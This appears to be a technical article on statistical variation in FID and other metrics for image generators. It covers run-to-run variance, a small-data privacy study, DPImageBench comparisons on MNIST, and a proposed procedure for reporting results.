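
Most papers train each generator once, so readers cannot tell how much of a reported difference between generators is due to chance. When Dufour and colleagues retrained an ImageNet diffusion model, FID varied 3.2 times as much between training runs as between sets of images from one trained network. Drawing ten times as many sets from one network would therefore make its average FID more precise but would not measure the larger variation between training runs.

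Dufour and colleagues then varied one source of randomness at a time. The random noise that a diffusion model learns to remove produced 77% of the full standard deviation on its own, the initial weights produced 67%, and the order of the training images produced 51%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because standard deviations do not simply add and the sources overlap. When the team kept all three the same, rounding differences between processors still led to different networks, but the networks' FIDs hardly varied.

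Larger models and longer training did not eliminate the variation between runs. Across four model sizes and 19 training lengths, the standard deviation of FID between runs stayed between 0.7% and 2.1% of the average, with a median of 1.3%. For the largest model, the best run reached in one million steps the FID that the worst run needed two million steps to reach. A paper that compared those two runs could report that a method halves training time, even though the runs differed only in their random numbers.

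Dufour and colleagues advise treating differences below about 2% as inconclusive, but this threshold is too lenient for comparing two single runs. If each run varies by 1.3%, the difference between them varies by about 1.8%, so two equally good generators would differ by over 2% in more than a quarter of comparisons. Elsewhere in the paper they suggest 3% to 4%, which is safer.

All these figures come from one family of diffusion models on one dataset. The 50 retrainings by Lucic and colleagues show more relative variation on smaller images. Each cell gives the average FID and the standard deviation, with the latter as a percentage of the average in brackets:

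| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 (6%) | 55.2 ± 2.3 (4%) |
| NS GAN | 6.8 ± 0.5 (7%) | 58.5 ± 1.9 (3%) |
| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 (8%) | 87.1 ± 47.5 (55%) |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 (25%) | 55.8 ± 0.9 (2%) |
| VAE | 23.8 ± 0.6 (3%) | 155.7 ± 11.6 (7%) |

Lucic and colleagues left outliers out of these calculations, so the full variation was larger for some models. GANs are unstable to train, which may explain more of the variation than dataset size does. The table shows that no single percentage applies to every generator. WGAN GP was the least consistent of the five on MNIST and the most consistent on CIFAR-10.

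### A study with 40 to 110 training images

In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026), Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues trained a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on ten images per class. The training sets were 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, 40 retinal scans from OCTMNIST and 110 abdominal scans from OrganAMNIST, all grayscale and 28×28 pixels. They varied the amount of privacy noise added during training (σ) from 0 upwards and trained each combination with three random seeds.

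Besides FID and the Inception Score, they calculated three scores that compare individual images. PSNR measures pixel differences, SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS compares the features of image patches. These are the results on MNIST at σ = 0.2, with the best value in each row in italics:

| Score | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 137.97 | *81.61* | 139.42 |
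| Inception Score (higher) | 1.88 | 2.05 | *2.11* |
| LPIPS (lower) | *0.38* | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| PSNR (higher) | *10.72* | 9.75 | 9.31 |
| SSIM (higher) | *0.65* | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Each of the three generators is best on at least one score. The VAE's good results are misleading because its digits were blurred. As σ rose from 0 to 0.4, its FID worsened from 28 to 169 and the accuracy of a classifier trained on its digits fell from about 60% to about 15%, but its PSNR and LPIPS improved. Blurring removes sharp, misplaced strokes, so it can reduce the average pixel error. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS also need pairs of images, and a newly generated digit has no real counterpart.

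FID tracked the usefulness of the VAE's images but not the GAN's. As the noise level σ rose from 0 to 0.3, the GAN's FID worsened from 50 to 92, while classifier accuracy rose from about 40% to 50%. Without noise, the GAN had produced only a few kinds of digit. Arroyo Galende and colleagues think the noise made its output more varied by keeping it from focusing too narrowly on its few training images.

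Synthetic images with similar FIDs can differ greatly in how useful they are for training a classifier. Without privacy noise, the VAE had an FID of about 50 on both medical datasets. A classifier trained on its abdominal scans reached about 60% accuracy, while one trained on its retinal scans did little better than guessing. None of the three generators produced useful retinal scans at any noise level.

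Three seeds are too few to separate close results, such as the FIDs of the VAE and the diffusion model in the table. The large conflicts between metrics are less likely to be due to chance, especially for the GAN, where accuracy stayed near 50% over a range of noise levels while FID kept getting worse.

### The leading generators on MNIST

DPImageBench gives PrivImage an FID of 2.3 on MNIST, DP-FETA 3.4 and PDP-Diffusion 3.8, each without an error bar. Whether these differences could be due to chance depends on how much each method varies between training runs, which the benchmark does not report. The table divides each gap by its standard deviation under three assumptions taken from other generators. Gaps above about 2 would be unlikely to arise by chance:

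| Assumed standard deviation between runs | PrivImage and DP-FETA (gap of 1.1) | DP-FETA and PDP-Diffusion (gap of 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% of FID, as for the ImageNet diffusion models | 21 | 6 |
| 7% of FID, similar to WGAN and NS GAN on MNIST | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.45 points, similar to WGAN and NS GAN on MNIST | 1.7 | 0.6 |

PrivImage's lead over DP-FETA would be convincing under the first two assumptions but not the third. DP-FETA's lead over PDP-Diffusion would be convincing only under the first. The first assumption is more plausible here than it would be for GANs because the leading generators are diffusion models. But private training adds random noise at every step, which may well increase the variation.

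The FLD results include a partial substitute for repeated runs, because Gong and colleagues varied how long PrivImage and PDP-Diffusion trained on ImageNet before they saw any digits:

| ImageNet training steps | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-Diffusion | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.83 | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| PrivImage | 2.23 | 2.48 | 2.62 | 2.80 | 2.90 |

PrivImage has a better FLD than PDP-Diffusion at all five training lengths, which is fairly good evidence that it is ahead on this measure. However, the benchmark's main results use 200,000 steps, where the gap is 0.60, compared with 0.08 to 0.25 at the other four lengths, so they probably exaggerate PrivImage's lead. With 25,000 steps, both methods would also beat DP-FETA's 2.7, the best MNIST score in the main results.

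Classifier accuracy does not establish which method is better either. DP-FETA leads PrivImage by 30 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.3 points, and the limited size of the test set alone gives that difference a standard error of about 0.2 points. Retraining the classifier adds more variation. For DP-LDM, Gong and colleagues report 94.3% when they chose the classifier by its test accuracy and 95.5% when they chose it on separate images. Choosing by test accuracy cannot give a lower result if the candidates are the same, so the figures probably come from separately trained classifiers.

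On MNIST, PrivImage has better FID and recall, while DP-FETA has better precision, FLD and classifier accuracy. To call PrivImage better, researchers would have to say on which measures. They would also have to train both methods several times with equal tuning and score them against digits that neither method had used. Each run should repeat every random step, including the noisy selection of ImageNet pictures in PrivImage and the creation of noisy average images in DP-FETA.

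The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gap. If the standard deviation is 0.45, a gap of 0.4 would need about ten runs of each method to reach twice its standard error. Two runs of each would be enough for a gap of 1.1, although estimating the standard deviation itself would take more.

### A reporting procedure

The following steps would make results on small benchmarks easier to trust:

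1. Score real images against real images. This gives a baseline for the dataset. *Clinically-guided Data Synthesis for Laryngeal Lesion Detection* (2025) used one because its real throat images varied so much that even two real sets had a high FID. Its formula simplifies to the baseline divided by the synthetic images' FID, the inverse of the ratio that Bhat and colleagues used for tissue images.

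2. Use equal sample sizes. Every generator should supply the same number of images, and so should the real set that takes the generator's place in the baseline. Otherwise, differences in finite-sample bias could look like differences in quality.

3. Keep the final reference images out of training and tuning. If the dataset is too small to spare many images, researchers can train several times and hold out a different part each time. This is harder with sensitive data, because every additional training run uses up some of the privacy budget.

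4. Fix the code that resizes the images and extracts their features, and publish it. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* notes that papers using PyTorch versions of FID report different numbers from those using the official TensorFlow version. The real-against-real baseline should go through the same code.

5. Use at least two feature extractors, chosen before the results are known. In the competition, the ranks of the top 500 labelled entries without memorisation differed by an average of 18.9% between two extractors. A second extractor is particularly important if the generator learned with help from the first, as *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* recognised when it added FIDs based on SwAV.

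6. Report the average and an interval over several training runs, not the best run. With three runs, a 95% interval extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average. With five runs it extends 1.2, and with ten it extends 0.7. Small differences therefore need more than three runs.

7. Test the images in their intended use, on real data. A score based on general image features may miss what matters for a particular task.

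The design of this last test depends on the task. *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* (2026) adds synthetic tumours to kidney scans to train a network that outlines real ones. It treats FID as supplementary and calculates it only around the tumour, because the rest of the scan would otherwise dominate the score. Its main criterion is how well the network outlines tumours, and it also counts false alarms in tumour-free scans.

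An average over all classes can hide a failure on the rare ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* found that no single FID for the whole dataset worked for every type of lesion, and advises measuring the effect on each class with held-out real images. Its method of choosing synthetic images scored about 0.015 higher than selection by FID, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives extra weight to missed lesions. The improvement appeared with one classifier but not with another, so testing more than one is worthwhile.

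FID can still help researchers decide which synthetic sets to test first. *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric* (2025) found some relationship between FID and how much synthetic images helped a network trained on a small set of retinal scans, although it tested only one type of GAN.

The number of synthetic images used for training can also affect how useful a generator appears. When Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained a classifier on one million synthetic CIFAR-10 images instead of 50,000 from the same generator, its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 86.0%. On MNIST, extra images brought virtually no benefit. A test of usefulness should therefore use as many synthetic images as people would use in practice.
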